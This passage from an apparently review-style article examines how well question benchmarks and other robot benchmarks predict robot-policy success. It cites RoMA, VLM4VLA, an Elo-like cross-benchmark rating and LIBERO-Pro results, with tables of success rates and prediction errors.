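*RoMA* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this conflict by having the model write its movements as text. The model, based on Qwen3.8-27B, points to an object in the image, calculates the object's position from the camera's known location and angle, and writes a command such as a shift in centimetres. It trained in simulated environments that GPT-6 Astra programmed, each with an automatic check for success.

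Hu and colleagues varied the number of environments while keeping the training time the same. They tested each version on LIBERO-Pro, which changes the object positions and instructions in LIBERO tasks. None of the versions had trained on LIBERO.

| Training environments | Success on LIBERO-Pro |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% |
| 100 | 11.1% |
| 500 | 21.2% |
| 1,000 | 27.9% |
| 5,000 | 56.1% |

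The original and final models were also scored on seven question tests, including college-level questions with images, mathematics and embodied reasoning. The changes ranged from +0.6 to −2.3 points, all small enough to be chance. The embodied reasoning score fell from 65.0 to 62.8. The question scores alone gave no reason to expect any difference in control.

Hu and colleagues mixed general questions into the training to preserve those abilities, so the stable scores are partly by design. They also report no question scores for the versions trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 environments, although scores on three of the tests held steady or improved during the first stage of the final model's training. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to use its abilities for control without getting better at the questions meant to measure them.

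The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, although freezing it had reduced the success of the policies in *VLM4VLA* by about half or more on SimplerEnv. The models differ in size and age as well as in how they produce movements, so it isn't certain why their results differ. Features learned for answering questions may be enough for a model that calculates positions from points in an image, but not for one that turns features directly into movements.

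### Predicting one robot benchmark from another

If question scores are poor predictors, results from another robot benchmark might do better. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, examined this with 395,092 attempts by 44 robot policies on four benchmarks. They put policies and tasks on one scale, like the Elo ratings in chess. If a policy has general capability μ and an adjustment γ for the benchmark, and a task has difficulty β, the expected score P follows from

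P / (1 − P) = 10^((μ + γ − β) / 400).

A policy rated 400 points above a task has 10-to-1 odds of succeeding at it, or an expected score of 91%. Policies that ran on several benchmarks link those benchmarks' scales.

To test the predictions, the researchers hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and estimated them from its results on the others. For comparison, they used the other policies' average on that benchmark as the prediction.

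| Hidden benchmark | Error of the scale, points | Error of the average, points | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 3.9 | 9.8 | 85% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 84% |
| SimplerEnv | 9.4 | 15.5 | 72% |
| LIBERO | 6.4 | 7.5 | 71% |

Over all 61 hidden cases, the error was 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the average. Scores on RoboBench's object questions ranked 19 of 28 pairs of models (68%) correctly for Calvin. They were right for all 12 pairs of a PaliGemma and a Qwen model, but for only 7 of the 16 pairs within a family. The 44 policies span almost four years of progress and differ in much more than their original model, which probably makes them easier to rank.

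Robot benchmarks are also unreliable predictors when the robots differ. LIBERO and SimplerEnv use one arm, while RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo use two. Predictions for RoboTwin 2.0 based on LIBERO alone were worse than assuming that every policy was average. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of LIBERO attempts but ranks 38th of the 44 policies in general capability. Its level is 657 points higher on LIBERO than on RoboDojo, which corresponds to about 44 times higher odds of success on tasks of equal difficulty.

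High LIBERO scores may partly reflect memorised movements. Hu and colleagues note that policies scoring above 90% on LIBERO can fall to zero on LIBERO-Pro and keep reaching for a target object that is no longer there. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) examines how much LIBERO success a policy could achieve by retrieving demonstrations alone. To the extent that copying demonstrations is enough, no test of understanding could predict the results well, because the robot wouldn't need to understand the task.

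### Trained policies and unmodified models

Most of this evidence concerns models whose weights change during robot training. In *VLM4VLA*, the finished policy outputs movements and no longer answers questions, so the question scores come from the model before that training. Unmodified models, such as those in PCA-Bench, EmbodiedBench and Embodied First Exam, use the same weights to answer questions and choose actions. Their question scores could therefore be better predictors of their decisions, even if the correlation in *VLM4VLA* is low.

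Some evidence suggests a closer link between question scores and robot performance. BEAR-Agent's tools improved both pointing scores and robot success, and in those trials the robot's grasp depended directly on the points an unmodified model chose. But Huang and colleagues found that Qwen-Max and GPT-6 Astra scored almost equally on spatial questions and very differently on planning tasks. Such comparisons cover too few models, or change too much besides the format, to give a reliable correlation.

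Unmodified models also have strengths and weaknesses that don't show up in one overall rating. GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth among the 44 policies in Yang, Goh and colleagues' analysis without any robot training, while GPT-5.5 ranks 39th with the same harness. The three language-model agents in the analysis scored 12 points higher than their ratings predict on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, but 7 points lower on tasks that need precision and 9 points lower on long tasks. The researchers caution that three agents on one benchmark are too few for a firm conclusion.

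Questions can be useful to a developer even if they don't predict a success rate. Li and colleagues used their 240 questions to decide how to build MotorMind. The models' judgments of progress and completion were imperfect, so the researchers combined them with measurements from the robot and kept each movement short enough for the model to revise its plan after seeing the effect.
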